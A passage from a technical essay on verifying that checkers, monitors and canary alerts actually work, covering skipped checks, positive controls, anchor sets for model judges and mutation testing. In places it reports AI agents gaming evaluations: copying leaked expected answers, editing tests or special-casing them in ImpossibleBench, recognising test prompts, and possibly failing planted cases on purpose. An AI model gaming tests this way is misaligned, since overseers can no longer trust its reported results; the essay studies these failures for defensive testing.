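A check that never fires may be broken, or the fault it looks for may never have occurred. The blank-screen detector samples a sparse grid of points on the screen and fires only if they all have nearly the same colour. Xu could tell that it was broken because it missed all 90 builds labelled blank, which puts its detection rate below 3.3% with 95% confidence.

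Adjusting the threshold would not fix the detector. Blank builds tend to be darker, but the best cut-off on average brightness would also flag 66% of the acceptable builds, so the detector has to measure something else.

The pipeline also skipped most of the checks that probe a running build when it judged the build unsafe to probe, and it recorded each skip as a pass. Across four runs, it skipped these checks on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. The runs came from the same pipeline in the same period and may share some builds, so the totals don't represent 1,867 independent builds. But the pattern appeared in every run, with skip rates on broken builds between 15.6% and 16.6%.

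These skips limit what any such check can achieve. Let *s* be the share of broken builds that the pipeline skips, and let *d* be the check's detection rate on the broken builds where it runs. A skipped build counts as a pass, so the detection rate in operation is

(1 − *s*) × *d*.

Since *d* cannot exceed 1, the rate in operation cannot exceed 1 − *s*. With *s* = 144/895, or about 16%, the maximum is about 84%. Better detection logic cannot raise that maximum, because the check does not run on the other 16% of broken builds. A check that caught 90% of the broken builds it ran on would catch about 76% of all broken builds.

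A stored bad example would have exposed this limit only if it was also unsafe to probe. Script-error was the only runtime check that the pipeline never skipped. It observes the page as it loads and does not need to probe it afterwards. It was also the only runtime check whose result remained significant after the statistical correction.

The pipeline recorded skipped probes as passes, but Xu's counts suggest that the skips were valuable evidence of broken builds. If the pipeline had refused every build it classified as unsafe to probe, that rule alone would have caught 16% of the broken builds in these samples and wrongly refused about 0.1% of the acceptable ones. The difference of 16 percentage points nearly equals that of the metadata check, the second-best check in the suite.

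Xu's labels are proxies, and errors in them would shift the 84% ceiling, because *s* is the skip rate among builds labelled broken. The screen tests whether a check is useful for blocking releases, so a check could detect its own target perfectly and still fail the screen because that fault rarely matters to users. That limitation does not affect the ceiling.

Xu recommends recording one of three states for every check on every item: it fired, it ran without firing, or it did not run. The pipeline already had this information but discarded it when summarising the results.

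### Findings that never reach the decision

A checker can run, find a fault and record it, and the item can still pass. Zhang and colleagues traced this failure in the coffee brand's ordering assistant, whose gate missed all 23 confirmed defects in one batch. The model that graded the conversations scored each one on whether the assistant understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice, and personalised its answers. The grading model could also describe a suspected bug in a free-text note.

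The grader wrote such notes on 125 of 220 test conversations, and the gate failed none of the 220. Of the notes, 114 described problems with the contents of the cart or with the step where the customer confirms an order. The scoring scheme had no category for either, and the grader filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one scenario, the customer mentions a dairy allergy partway through the order and then asks the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A safe assistant would check the cart against the allergy. The grader marked cases of this kind as tone problems.

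Even correct filing would not have changed the verdict. The gate failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule about a single turn, and it never read the grader's scores or notes. An earlier set of 381 conversations confirms this. The gate failed 121 of them, all because the assistant returned no response, and it passed all 144 in which the assistant responded and the grader wrote a note.

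Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. They call this the easiest improvement available, but they did not test it, and their figures suggest that many of the notes were false alarms. Blocking every conversation with a note would have stopped 125 of the 220 (57%). When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The samples may differ, and Zhang and colleagues believe that both people missed some defects. The notes do show that information about faults was being lost, but a team in this position should measure their false-positive rate before letting them block anything.

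The authors also expect new categories to do little for faults that can be found only by comparing several turns of a conversation. For those, they suggest giving the grader a record of how the cart and the pending order changed from turn to turn.

Xu found the opposite gap in the vision model that judges finished builds. The record listed no issue for 32.5% of its rejections. These rejections took effect, but nobody reading the record could tell what was wrong with the build or whether the judge was right. In a test with known-bad items, a rejection with no recorded reason doesn't show that the checker detected the intended fault. It would still raise the measured detection rate, even if the judge had objected to something irrelevant.

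### Positive controls

Every method so far relies on records the system keeps about itself. A positive control adds a case with a known right answer, run alongside the test to show that the test could have produced the opposite result.

*Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses positive controls in a benchmark where AI models build a harness, the software that runs a language model's tools and controls its access to files. One requirement is that the harness's file-reading tool must not open files outside the agent's workspace. The test places a link to an outside file inside the workspace, then has a scripted stand-in for the language model ask the harness to read it. The harness passes if the file's contents do not appear in the next request to the model.

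A harness whose reading tool doesn't work at all would also pass. Ge and colleagues identify three ways in which this kind of pass can be empty, and pair each with a control:

| Control | What the tester does | What it means if the control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Reads an ordinary file and looks for its contents in the request to the model | Tool results never reach the place where the test looks |
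| Same form | Opens the same link through the command line, which the rule does not restrict | The harness cannot open the outside file by any route, so nothing shows that it blocked the read |
| Reverse | Reads a similar link that points to a permitted file | The harness refuses all links, including legitimate ones |

If a control fails, the benchmark counts every test that depends on it as failed, even if the test itself passed. In total, 130 of the 328 tests depend on at least one control. Controls are most needed when a test requires that something does *not* appear, because a program that does nothing meets that requirement. A test that requires a particular file to exist at the end does not have this weakness.

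*ProbeAgent* used similar controls, a reference solution and an idle agent, but they tested a checker's verdict on a whole task. The controls in *Doc2Harness* change one thing at a time, so a failure also indicates which part of the observation broke. But each control covers only a condition that someone thought to test.

Measuring tools need positive controls as much as checkers do. Hill's own tools reported success seven times while measuring nothing. In one case, a tool that disabled a verifier's rules one at a time to see whether any test detected the change returned a perfect score of 1.000. Bhardwaj and colleagues guard against this in an experiment on how many attempts an agent uses before stopping. Their script prints results only after two controls have worked, one run that must succeed and one that must stall. Without these controls, a script that ran nothing would have reported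 zero attempts where the prediction was also zero, which would have looked like perfect agreement.

### A procedure for one checker

The engineers with the credential scanner can combine these methods in four steps before measuring any detection rate, and repeat the main parts once the scanner is in daily use.

1. **Run positive controls along the real route.** The engineers put a fake key in a test commit and upload it the way a programmer would. They try it in a small commit and in one as large as the largest they normally receive, because the scanner may time out on large ones. They also upload a harmless commit, which the scanner must accept. If any control gives the wrong answer, they disregard the passes from that route until they have found the cause.

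2. **Compare the work done with an independent count.** Git can list every file that a commit changes. The engineers take the expected number from that list, before the scanner removes any file types or renamed files, and compare it with the number of files scanned. Files that they exclude on purpose appear as a separate figure. They then disable the scanner completely and confirm that the gate turns red.

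3. **Record three states.** For each file and rule, the record shows whether the rule fired, ran without firing or did not run, with a reason in the last case. The engineers decide in advance what follows from "did not run". A timeout might hold the commit for a slower scan, for instance. They also compare the skip rates on known bad and known good commits, since a skip rate that is higher on bad ones lowers the ceiling on detection.

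4. **Follow findings to the decision, and decisions back to findings.** The engineers trigger each type of finding that should block an upload, including any that arrive as a free-text note or a low score, and confirm that the upload stops. Then they take a sample of refused uploads and look for the finding behind each one. If the scanner refused the fake key only because the file was too large, the test has not yet shown that it can detect a key.

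## Canary and heartbeat tests in operation

The four steps above show that the scanner worked on the day the engineers carried them out. The next day, a password may expire, an update may remove a rule, or a firewall may start blocking the scanner's messages, and any of these can happen without producing an error. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that when a safety classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, there is no signal until someone labels the items it judged, which can take days or weeks.

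Two kinds of test run continuously alongside the real work. A heartbeat is a signal sent at regular intervals, and an alarm goes off if it is missing. A canary is a harmless item sent through the working system to confirm that the checker flags it.

### The alert that always fires

The best-documented heartbeat comes from Prometheus, a monitoring program that collects measurements from servers and checks them against alert rules, such as "this disk is more than 90% full". When a rule is true, Prometheus sends an alert to a second program, Alertmanager, which forwards it to a mailbox or a paging service. If any part of this system breaks, the engineers receive no alerts, just as they would if nothing were wrong.

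PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes the remedy in three steps:

1. The engineers add a rule, usually named Watchdog, whose condition is always true. The condition is `vector(1)`, an expression that just returns the number 1.
2. Alertmanager sends the resulting alert to an outside service every few minutes.
3. The outside service expects an alert at that interval, plus some slack, and contacts the engineers itself if none arrives.

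Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. According to Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, the likely causes of a missing heartbeat include a misconfigured Alertmanager, bad credentials, a wrong address and a firewall. One heartbeat covers all of these faults, and Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends a single test of the whole path over separate alerts on each part.

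Grafana Labs' *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor all other Prometheus servers* (2021) describes a heartbeat test in operation. The company ran duplicate copies of Prometheus and Alertmanager in different regions, but it rolled out each new configuration to all of them, so one bad configuration could silence every copy. It now sends an always-firing alert through Prometheus and Alertmanager to the paging service PagerDuty every 15 minutes. PagerDuty forwards the alert to Dead Man's Snitch, which should receive at least one an hour. PagerDuty closes each alert after ten minutes so that the next one counts as new.

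With an hourly setting, the alarm can come more than an hour after the chain breaks. *Snitch Check-In & Alert Overview*, from Dead Man's Snitch, explains that the service checks whether a signal arrived only at the end of each period. If the chain breaks just after a signal arrives early in one period, the alarm comes at the end of the next, almost two periods later. Under that rule, the delay with Grafana's intervals would be between 45 minutes and two hours.

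The Watchdog alert doesn't test any detection rules. Its condition doesn't depend on any measurements, so it would stay true even if Prometheus had stopped collecting data from every server or someone had deleted all the other rules. It also may not test the route that real alerts take. In an early version, *Prometheus Alertmanager meta-monitoring* (Stapelberg, 2015) sent the test alert by email, with its own notification settings so that nobody would change them by accident, and sent real alerts to a pager. A fault in the pager settings would not have stopped the test emails.

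### A planted event for one rule

To test a detection rule in operation, someone has to send it something to detect. Hutelmyer (2022), in *Synthetics*, describes how to do this in a security system that collects logs and compares them with patterns of suspicious activity. Hutelmyer works for the retailer Target. If a rule looks for visits to a particular web address, the test submits a log record of such a visit, although nobody made one. The test has three stages:

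1. **Submission.** The test system sends the record to the normal log collector at a set frequency.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The record passes through the same stages as any other log, and the rule should produce an alert.
3. **Validation.** The test system marks the event as passed if the alert appears, or as failed if a time limit runs out first.

A tag on the record can send the alert down a silent route, so that nobody gets up at night for a test.

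A canary of this kind is a frozen known-bad case moved from the test machine into the live system. It shows that the rule still matches this record and that the alert still gets through. Like EICAR's separate signature file, it does not test the other rules.

Hutelmyer also hopes to catch changes in the logs, as when the value that a rule reads moves from "Field X" to "Field Y". If the test system writes the log record itself and keeps using Field X, the canary will still pass after the real logs have changed. To catch the change, the test has to start before the record is written, for example by having a test machine visit a harmless address listed in the rule.

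Two tools for GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, differ in whether they test detection itself. AWS's *Generating sample findings in GuardDuty* describes a function that fills the list of findings with one sample of each type, using placeholder values. This tests filters and the routing of findings, but not detection. The tool in AWS's *Testing and evaluating GuardDuty detections* simulates suspicious activity, such as a machine contacting a Bitcoin-mining domain, to test whether GuardDuty detects it.

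That tool covers over 100 combinations of finding type and resource, but no findings that depend on learning what is normal for a customer. AWS recommends running it in a separate, nonproduction account. If a detection feature is off, the tool asks for permission to turn it on for the test and turns it off afterwards, so the test can succeed in an account where the feature is normally off.

### Choosing how many canaries to send, and how often

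Suppose the invented company sends its scanner one canary an hour, and the scanner stops completely at a random moment. The next canary is due 0 to 60 minutes later, or 30 minutes on average. The time limit adds to that delay, so with a ten-minute limit, the alarm comes an average of 40 minutes after the scanner stops, and 70 minutes at worst.

Partial failures take longer to show up. If the scanner drops a random 5% of commits, the first canary it drops will on average be the twentieth, about 19.5 hours after the fault begins. If it drops only large commits, it will never drop a small canary.

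Testing each rule separately takes more canaries than testing the pipeline as a whole. For a scanner with 43 rules, like the one Mishra studied, hourly canaries for every rule add up to 1,032 a day. The team could instead send one pipeline canary every five minutes and test each rule once a day, for a total of 331. The average wait for the next relevant canary would then be two and a half minutes after a complete stoppage, but 12 hours after a single rule breaks. Since rules often break when someone edits them, the team can shorten the longer wait by also sending the rule canaries after every change.

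### Making the canary look like real work

A forensic laboratory in Houston has tested its analysts with disguised samples since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division prepares samples with known answers. The division's staff invent names and dates of birth, obtain case numbers from the police records system, use police packaging and submit the samples at the police property room. Since 2017, the laboratory's information system has been able to hide which samples are tests from everyone outside the quality division. Of the 973 test samples submitted by 2018, analysts recognised 51 as tests.

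Disguising test samples matters because people do better when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories produced both misses and false alarms more often on disguised samples than on declared ones.

Software canaries often carry a visible label. In Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation*, each simulated event is labeled "SIMULATION" when it enters the live system, and the detection rules run on it with the label attached. The system then keeps any resulting detection out of security cases, automated responses and the dashboards that analysts watch. This prevents false alarms, but the canary can pass even when the step that opens a case is broken. The exclusion could also hide a real attack if its records carried the same label.

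A safer design leaves the canaries unmarked and gives the list of them only to the receiver at the end of the alert path. For the credential scanner, the receiver could store a fingerprint of each fake key and cancel the page just before it goes out to a human. The engineers should still let an occasional canary reach the person on call, since otherwise nobody tests that last step.

The canary should also be as long and difficult as real items. Leong found that monitors built on reasoning models can fail when their output limit is too low, because hidden reasoning counts toward that limit. The model then returns an empty answer and the surrounding software assigns a default score, much as Xu's pipeline recorded skipped checks as passes. With OpenAI's o3 model, half of the benign prompts got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while harmful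 prompts with an added attack string needed a limit of 117 to reach the same rate.

With a limit of 80 tokens, most simple canaries would get a real score and most of these attacks would not. Leong's comparison does not separate the effects of harmful content, length and the attack string, but any of the three would be a reason not to use a short, simple canary.

### Independent receivers and changing items

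The receiver should share as little as possible with the system it watches. Stapelberg used a script on Google's servers that searched a mailbox every day and sent a warning if no test alert had arrived for two days. The script used different code and machines from the monitoring system, so a bug in that system or a hardware failure would not disable both. Stapelberg's instructions also include a positive control for the receiver. Running the script before setting up the test alert should produce a warning that the alert is missing.

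A canary that never changes can lose its value, because an engineer may add it to a list of exceptions to stop the alerts, or a model may see it in training data. Companies that pay crowd workers to label data met this problem early. They mix in "gold" questions with known answers to measure each worker's accuracy, but *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers start to flag such questions when the pool is small and the questions repeat. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports writing 11,290 different attention checks so that workers could not memorise them.

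A model judge may recognise a canary even if it has never seen that one before. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models tried to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 for each model. These studies looked at models under test rather than models working as checkers, so they give a reason to disguise canaries but don't show that a judge treats canaries differently from real cases.

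Changing the item also lets the canary find more faults. The SendGrid rule described earlier missed keys that ended in a hyphen, about 1 in 64. A fixed canary that ends in a letter would never reveal this, but a fresh random SendGrid key every hour would reveal it after 64 hours on average. That one failure would be followed by a long run of passes, so the engineers have to save and rerun every failing item rather than assume a temporary network fault.

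### Cases that nobody should pass

In a related technique, passing a test case triggers the alarm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes a set of 47 cases for testing AI agents that review contracts. By mistake, one case required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard opening passage as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would give that answer, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47. The agents had found saved results from earlier tests on the same machine and copied the expected answers. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the score fell to 68.1%.

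Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a reason to look for leaked answers. A planted case is a better signal than the total score, because an agent that has seen the answers to only half the cases will rarely get a perfect score but has a 50% chance of having seen the answer to a given planted case. With three planted cases, the chance that it has seen at least one of the answers is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. An agent could avoid detection by deliberately failing the planted cases, although Wahi has not observed this.

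The team also needs to confirm that the case is impossible to pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built the *ImpossibleBench* benchmarks from such cases by changing software tests to contradict the written instructions. To verify the tasks based on repairs to real software, they ran each altered test on the original correct repair and on an empty one, both of which should fail. In 8.8% of the tasks where they had altered a single expected value, one of the repairs passed, so they removed those tasks.

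GPT-5 passed 76% of the remaining single-change tasks, each time by breaking the instructions. For example, it edited the tests or wrote code that recognised a particular test. Hiding the tests from the models cut such passes almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

### Anchor sets for model judges

When a language model is the judge, its supplier can also change it without notice. If a chatbot's average score falls, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) distinguishes the two with an anchor set, a frozen set of items that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these items at regular intervals. Neither the items nor the human scores change, so a lasting change in the gap between the human and judge scores has to come from the judge.

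Li measures the evidence for drift by betting against the claim that the judge is unchanged. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, and every re-scored anchor multiplies the stake by a factor that averages 1 if the judge is unchanged and tends to exceed 1 if the judge has drifted in the predicted direction. If the judge is unchanged, the chance that a stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often someone checks. For one data set Li runs ten bets, one for upward and one for downward drift on each of five scoring criteria, so the chance of any false alarm at 100 is at most 10%.

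Li then replaced the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of chatbot answers. This raised the average score on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors, and one re-scored for every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. It typically needed 498 answers after the change, or about 100 re-scored anchors. With 50 anchors, and one re-scored for every 20 answers, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. Both the number of anchors and the re-scoring frequency differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

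Using too few anchors can also lead a team to misidentify the cause of falling scores. In a simulation where the judge became harsher, the test with fewer anchors wrongly identified the chatbot as the cause in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling scores set off the chatbot's alarm before the anchors had supplied enough evidence that the judge had changed. The test with more anchors never made this error.

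An anchor set can miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as computer code, because the anchors on other topics dilute the evidence. The human scores can also go out of date when people's standards change. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores then no longer reflects the judge alone, so Li recommends having people relabel the anchors from time to time.

### Seeing a partial fall in the detection rate

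Suppose an update lowers the invented scanner's detection rate from 95% to 85%. The miss rate triples, from 5% to 15%, but a fixed canary will probably still pass. If the engineers picked the canary at random from the keys the scanner used to catch, the chance that the scanner now misses it is 10/95, or about 11%. The real chance is probably lower because people tend to choose plain examples, and sending the same key more often does not raise it.

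To see the fall, the team needs varied cases. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for the number needed to detect a rise in a proportion from *p*₀ to *p*₁:

*N* ≥ [(*z*₁₋α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here α is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 1 − β is the chance of detecting the rise, known as the power. The *z* values come from the normal distribution. For a miss rate that rises from 5% to 15%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the sum is

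[(1.645 × √0.0475 + 0.842 × √0.1275) / 0.10]² ≈ 43.4,

so the team needs 44 cases. They should be fresh cases drawn at random from the kind of traffic the claim is about. The formula is an approximation, and a correction that NIST also gives raises the number to 54. Exact calculation supports the larger figure. With 54 cases and an alarm at six or more misses, the false-alarm rate is 5.2% and the power is 84%. With 44 cases and an alarm at five, they are 6.7% and 81%.

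Sending a different canary every hour would supply 44 cases in under two days. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more cases, about 150 for a fall from 95% to 90% by the same formula. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses a canary set for small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The set has 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, and the paper tracks the largest fall in detection rate. The researchers chose this set after scoring the attacks, and no attack tried to evade it.

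If the scanner always gives the same verdict on the same item, the team can detect a change sooner by rerunning a fixed set of items. With 15 varied keys that the scanner used to catch, there is about an 80% chance that at least one now gets through. A new miss shows only that the scanner has changed, since the update may have fixed as many cases as it broke.

Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh cases every night, has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a 30-day month when nothing has changed. Li found the same problem in a common way of monitoring model judges. Repeating a 5% test after every new observation raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which the judge had not changed. Li's bets avoid this because they limit false alarms over the whole period.

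A passing canary can therefore report that one item still triggers an alert by one route, and a failing one that something on that route has changed. It cannot report a detection rate. For the credential scanner, the tests divide the work as follows:

| What goes wrong | Heartbeat through the scanner's alert path | Fixed SendGrid canary ending in a letter | 54 fresh, varied keys |
|---|---|---|---|
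| Alerts no longer leave the company's network | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Someone deletes the SendGrid rule | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm only if the set has enough SendGrid keys |
| Someone deletes a different rule | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm only if the set has enough keys of that kind |
| The SendGrid rule misses keys ending in a hyphen | No alarm | No alarm | Rarely an alarm |
| The detection rate falls from 95% to 85% | No alarm | Usually no alarm | Alarm in about 84% of cases |
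| Someone picks a key that the scanner misses | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

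## Testing each rule by switching it off

A canary tests only the rule it triggers, and a team rarely knows which of the scanner's other rules its tests protect. To find out, the team can delete one rule at a time from a copy of the scanner and run the tests after each deletion. If every test still passes without a rule, an ordinary edit could remove that rule without anyone noticing.

Programmers call this mutation testing. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* traces it to a 1971 student paper. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the program's tests on every mutant. If any test gives a different result on a mutant than on the original, the tests have killed that mutant. Otherwise the mutant has survived, and it marks a place where the code could break without any test failing.

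People usually use this method to evaluate the tests of ordinary software. Here the program being changed is the checker, and each change removes one reason for refusing an item. Altering the items that the checker reads is a different test, which measures how many faults the checker finds.

### The procedure

1. List every statement or table entry that can make the checker refuse an item, and record how many there are.
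2. Run all the tests on the unchanged checker, and stop if any of them fails.
3. Disable one refusal in a fresh copy and leave the rest alone.
4. Run the tests on that copy. If any test fails, the refusal counts as detected. If none fails, it is a survivor.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every refusal on the list.
6. Go through the survivors. Write a test for each one that some input can reach, and delete or exclude the others, with a reason.

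The mutation score is

score = refusals detected / (refusals on the list − refusals excluded).

If the hypothetical scanner has 43 rules, the engineers exclude one, and the tests detect the loss of 30 of the remaining 42, the score is 30/42, or about 0.71.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input. No test could kill these "equivalent" mutants, so Jia and Harman leave them out of the score. No program can find them all, because program equivalence is undecidable in general, so people have to judge some of them by hand. A team can therefore easily cheat by calling any inconvenient surviving mutant equivalent.

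Hill applied the method to the evidence-bundle verifier described earlier and, in a later version, excluded only three of the 146 refusal statements. Each of the three handles a failure to read a file that the verifier has just read in full, so only a change to the file between the two readings could trigger it. The tool also stores the number of lines each exclusion should match and stops if the number is wrong.

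The total needs the same protection. When Hill rewrote four refusals as calls to one shared helper function, the verifier behaved as before, but the list shrank from 146 to 143. A test for any one of the four would then have counted as covering all of them. Hill's tool now stops if the total changes unexpectedly.

Overlapping rules can make a good test look useless. Suppose the scanner's cloud-key rule and its backup rule for random-looking strings both match the stored cloud key. With the cloud-key rule switched off, the backup rule still rejects the file, so the nightly test still passes. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) switches off the interfering rule in both the original and the mutant, so that the two differ only in the rule under test. It counts these results separately because they hold only while the other rule is off. The scanner's engineers could also make the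 test pass only if the cloud-key rule is reported as having fired.

A checker with hundreds of refusal rules may need a coarser first pass. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) describes removing a function's whole body and returning a fixed value instead. It cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which tests did not detect this change for a median of 10.1% of the functions. If each rule is its own function, the engineers can make each one return "accept" in turn.

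### Seventy-five refusals that no test protected

Hill's verifier reads bundles, each of which lists its own checks for recalculating its headline numbers. The verifier records a named reason for each fault it finds, and rejects the bundle if it has recorded any. Accepted bundles and their headline numbers go into a public registry, so a false number that the verifier misses is published.

The code contained 112 statements that add a reason to the list. Hill replaced them one at a time with a statement that does nothing. A deletion counted as detected if any of three things happened:

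- One of the 114 ordinary tests failed.
- The verifier stopped accepting a known-good bundle.
- The verifier stopped refusing one of 16 tampered bundles.

Hill's tests detected 37 of the 112 deletions, a score of 0.330. Deleting any one of the other 75 refusals left every test passing. Of those 75, 26 compare declared totals with recomputed ones, mostly in the code for one type of bundle that no audit had had a reason to examine.

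Some of the 75 may have been unreachable, since Hill did not look for an input that reaches each one in this version. Probably only a few were, because by the later version Hill had tests for all 143 refusals that were not excluded, and in the whole exercise had found only two that no bundle could trigger. That count of two omits the excluded lines that only a badly timed file change could reach.

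A score of 0.330 is poor but not extreme. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) reports a similar experiment on 27 long-lived Java libraries, with 6,627 deletions of "throw" statements, which Java programs use to signal that something is wrong. Based on the paper's combined counts, the libraries' tests detected about 71% of the deletions, but the results for single libraries ranged from 22% to 100%. The tests also ran throw statements less often than other code. The comparison is loose because a throw statement in a library is not the same as a refusal in a verifier, but in both cases the tests mostly follow the path where nothing goes wrong.

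### Why 16 bad examples can detect at most 16 deletions

Hill wrote the 16 tampered bundles to prove that the verifier can refuse. In the main run, they could not detect anything that the ordinary tests missed, because those tests already compared the verifier's exact output on each bundle with the expected output. Hill therefore ran the 112 deletions again without the ordinary tests. The bundles alone detected 10, a score of 0.089.

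Better-chosen bundles could not have helped much. Let *R* be the set of refusal statements that fire on a given tampered bundle. The verifier refuses the bundle as long as *R* contains at least one statement, so deleting statement *i* changes the verdict only if *i* is the only statement in *R*. Each bundle can therefore reveal the deletion of at most one statement, and *n* bundles at most *n*. For Hill's verifier, the largest share of deletions the bundles could reveal is 16/112, or about 0.143.

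Ten of the bundles each detected one missing rule, the most any bundle can detect, and the other six detected none. A bundle that breaks two rules can't show that either is missing, because the other will still reject it. Adding more violations to a bad example to be safe therefore makes it worse at detecting a missing rule.

The ceiling holds for tests that record only whether the checker accepted or refused. If the test also compares the complete list of reasons, a bundle that triggers three refusals can reveal the loss of any of the three. Comparing reasons also exposes refusals made for the wrong reason. When someone downloaded Hill's project on Windows with the default settings, the version-control program changed the line endings in the files, so their digital fingerprints no longer matched. The verifier still refused all the tampered bundles, by then 20 of them, and a script that checked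 only the verdicts reported success. But 14 of the 20 no longer triggered the refusal Hill had written them to trigger.

If a test looks only at whether the checker accepts or rejects a case, covering every rule takes at least one bad case per rule, each aimed at that rule. In *Beyond Natural Language*, He and Liu (2026) cover categories of rejection rather than individual rules. The checker for their language, which is meant for AI agents doing science, has 14 classes of rejection, each with its own minimal bad program.

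### Four forgeries and what the repairs bought

Before measuring anything, Hill had found four ways to get a false bundle accepted, all after an outside auditor had found the earlier faults and Hill had accepted the auditor's repairs:

- **Numbers written as text.** The verifier compared only numerical values. A headline count of "9999" in quotation marks passed without any comparison.
- **A deleted check.** The bundle needed at least one check, but nothing required a check for every evidence file. An issuer could delete the check that recomputed an inconvenient number.
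- **A capital letter.** One type of bundle weights security failures by severity, and the verifier gave any unknown label a weight of zero. In Hill's example, failed cases carried 10 of 22 points, for a vulnerability score of 0.45. Changing "critical" to "Critical", and capitalising the other labels on failed cases in the same way, reduced it to 0.
- **A deleted stamp.** The verifier compared identifying stamps in the evidence with the declared ones only if the evidence contained them. It refused wrong stamps by name and accepted missing ones.

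For three of these forgeries, the refusal that should have fired was among the 75 survivors. For the deleted check, nobody had written a refusal. The mutation run would therefore have pointed Hill to three of the four, along with 72 other places to look. A later run over 143 refusals took under six minutes on an Apple M4 computer.

Hill repaired all four faults and added a tampered bundle for each. Hill then wrote 75 tests, one for each refusal that had survived the original run.

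| State of the verifier | Deletions detected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 37 of 112 | 0.330 |
| Four forgeries repaired, four tampered bundles added | 39 of 119 | 0.328 |
| 75 tests added for the original survivors | 112 of 119 | 0.941 |
| Later version, three refusals excluded | 143 of 143 | 1.000 |

After the repairs, the verifier refuses all four forgeries. The repairs added seven refusal statements, but the tests detected when a statement was switched off for only two of them. For the original 112 statements, that number stayed at 37, so the repairs did not improve test coverage of the original rules.

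Much of the rise from 0.328 to 0.941 follows from the definition of the score, so it is weaker evidence for testing every rule than it appears. Each new test supplies a bundle that triggers one chosen refusal and requires the exact list of reasons, so deleting that refusal changes the list and makes the test fail. Seventy-five tests that each work as intended should add about 75/119, or 0.63, and the actual gain was 0.61. This gain shows that Hill finished the list of jobs, but it is not evidence that the verifier now catches any more forgeries. The two efforts also differed in size, with 75 tests against four repairs and four bundles, and Hill did not try putting the effort of 75 tests into another approach.

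Two results did not follow from the definition. First, nearly every refusal had a bundle that could trigger it, which nobody knew beforehand. Second, the score revealed a later omission. When Hill added a new comparison without testing it, the score dropped to 0.925, below the required 0.940, and the automated build failed. The score fell four times over the project's recorded runs, each time because new refusals lacked enough tests, not because the tests had stopped detecting old ones. This is the best argument for running the procedure after every change.

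### A perfect score from a failing test suite

The first run after the four repairs gave 119 of 119 instead of 39 of 119. One of the new rules correctly refused two real bundles that two tests still expected the verifier to accept. Those tests failed on the unmutated verifier, so they also failed on every mutant, and the tool counted each failure as a detection.

Step 2 of the procedure prevents this. Jia and Harman give the same requirement, and Hill notes that PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, refuses to start if any test is failing. Yin and colleagues used mutation to vet the test cases in a benchmark of 222 tasks, with a stricter rule for detection. They counted a mutant as detected only if the original and altered checkers both returned a proper verdict on the same case and the verdicts differed, so a crash did not count. Their test cases detected all 1,410 combinations of task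 and change, but a task had to reach 100% to pass the vetting, so this figure is weak evidence of how well people normally test checkers.

The false 1.000 was one of the seven instrument failures mentioned earlier. A script once reported that the verifier had refused all 16 tampered bundles when the verifier had not started, because the script treated any error code as a refusal. Months later, a wrong file path produced the same false result, but this time the known-good bundle was also reported as refused, which exposed the error. In another case, Hill edited a file under the wrong name and so tested an unmodified bundle. An automated build was supposed to download other projects for additional tests, but a doubled folder name made it skip those tests.

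### What a perfect score leaves out

The later version of the verifier passed all its tests beforehand and scored 1.000, but it still accepted a bundle it should have refused. The auditor had replaced one of the evidence files with a symbolic link, which points to a file elsewhere on the same computer. The verifier followed the link, found the right contents and reported that the bundle was complete. It would have refused the same bundle on a computer without the other file. The code had no statement that refused links leading outside the bundle, so there was none to delete, and the missing rule could not lower the score.

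The same version also accepted accuracy figures that disagreed with the underlying recorded failures, because no rule compared the two for most entries. The list omitted six more places where the program rejects a bundle, because these stop the program directly instead of adding a reason to the list of faults.

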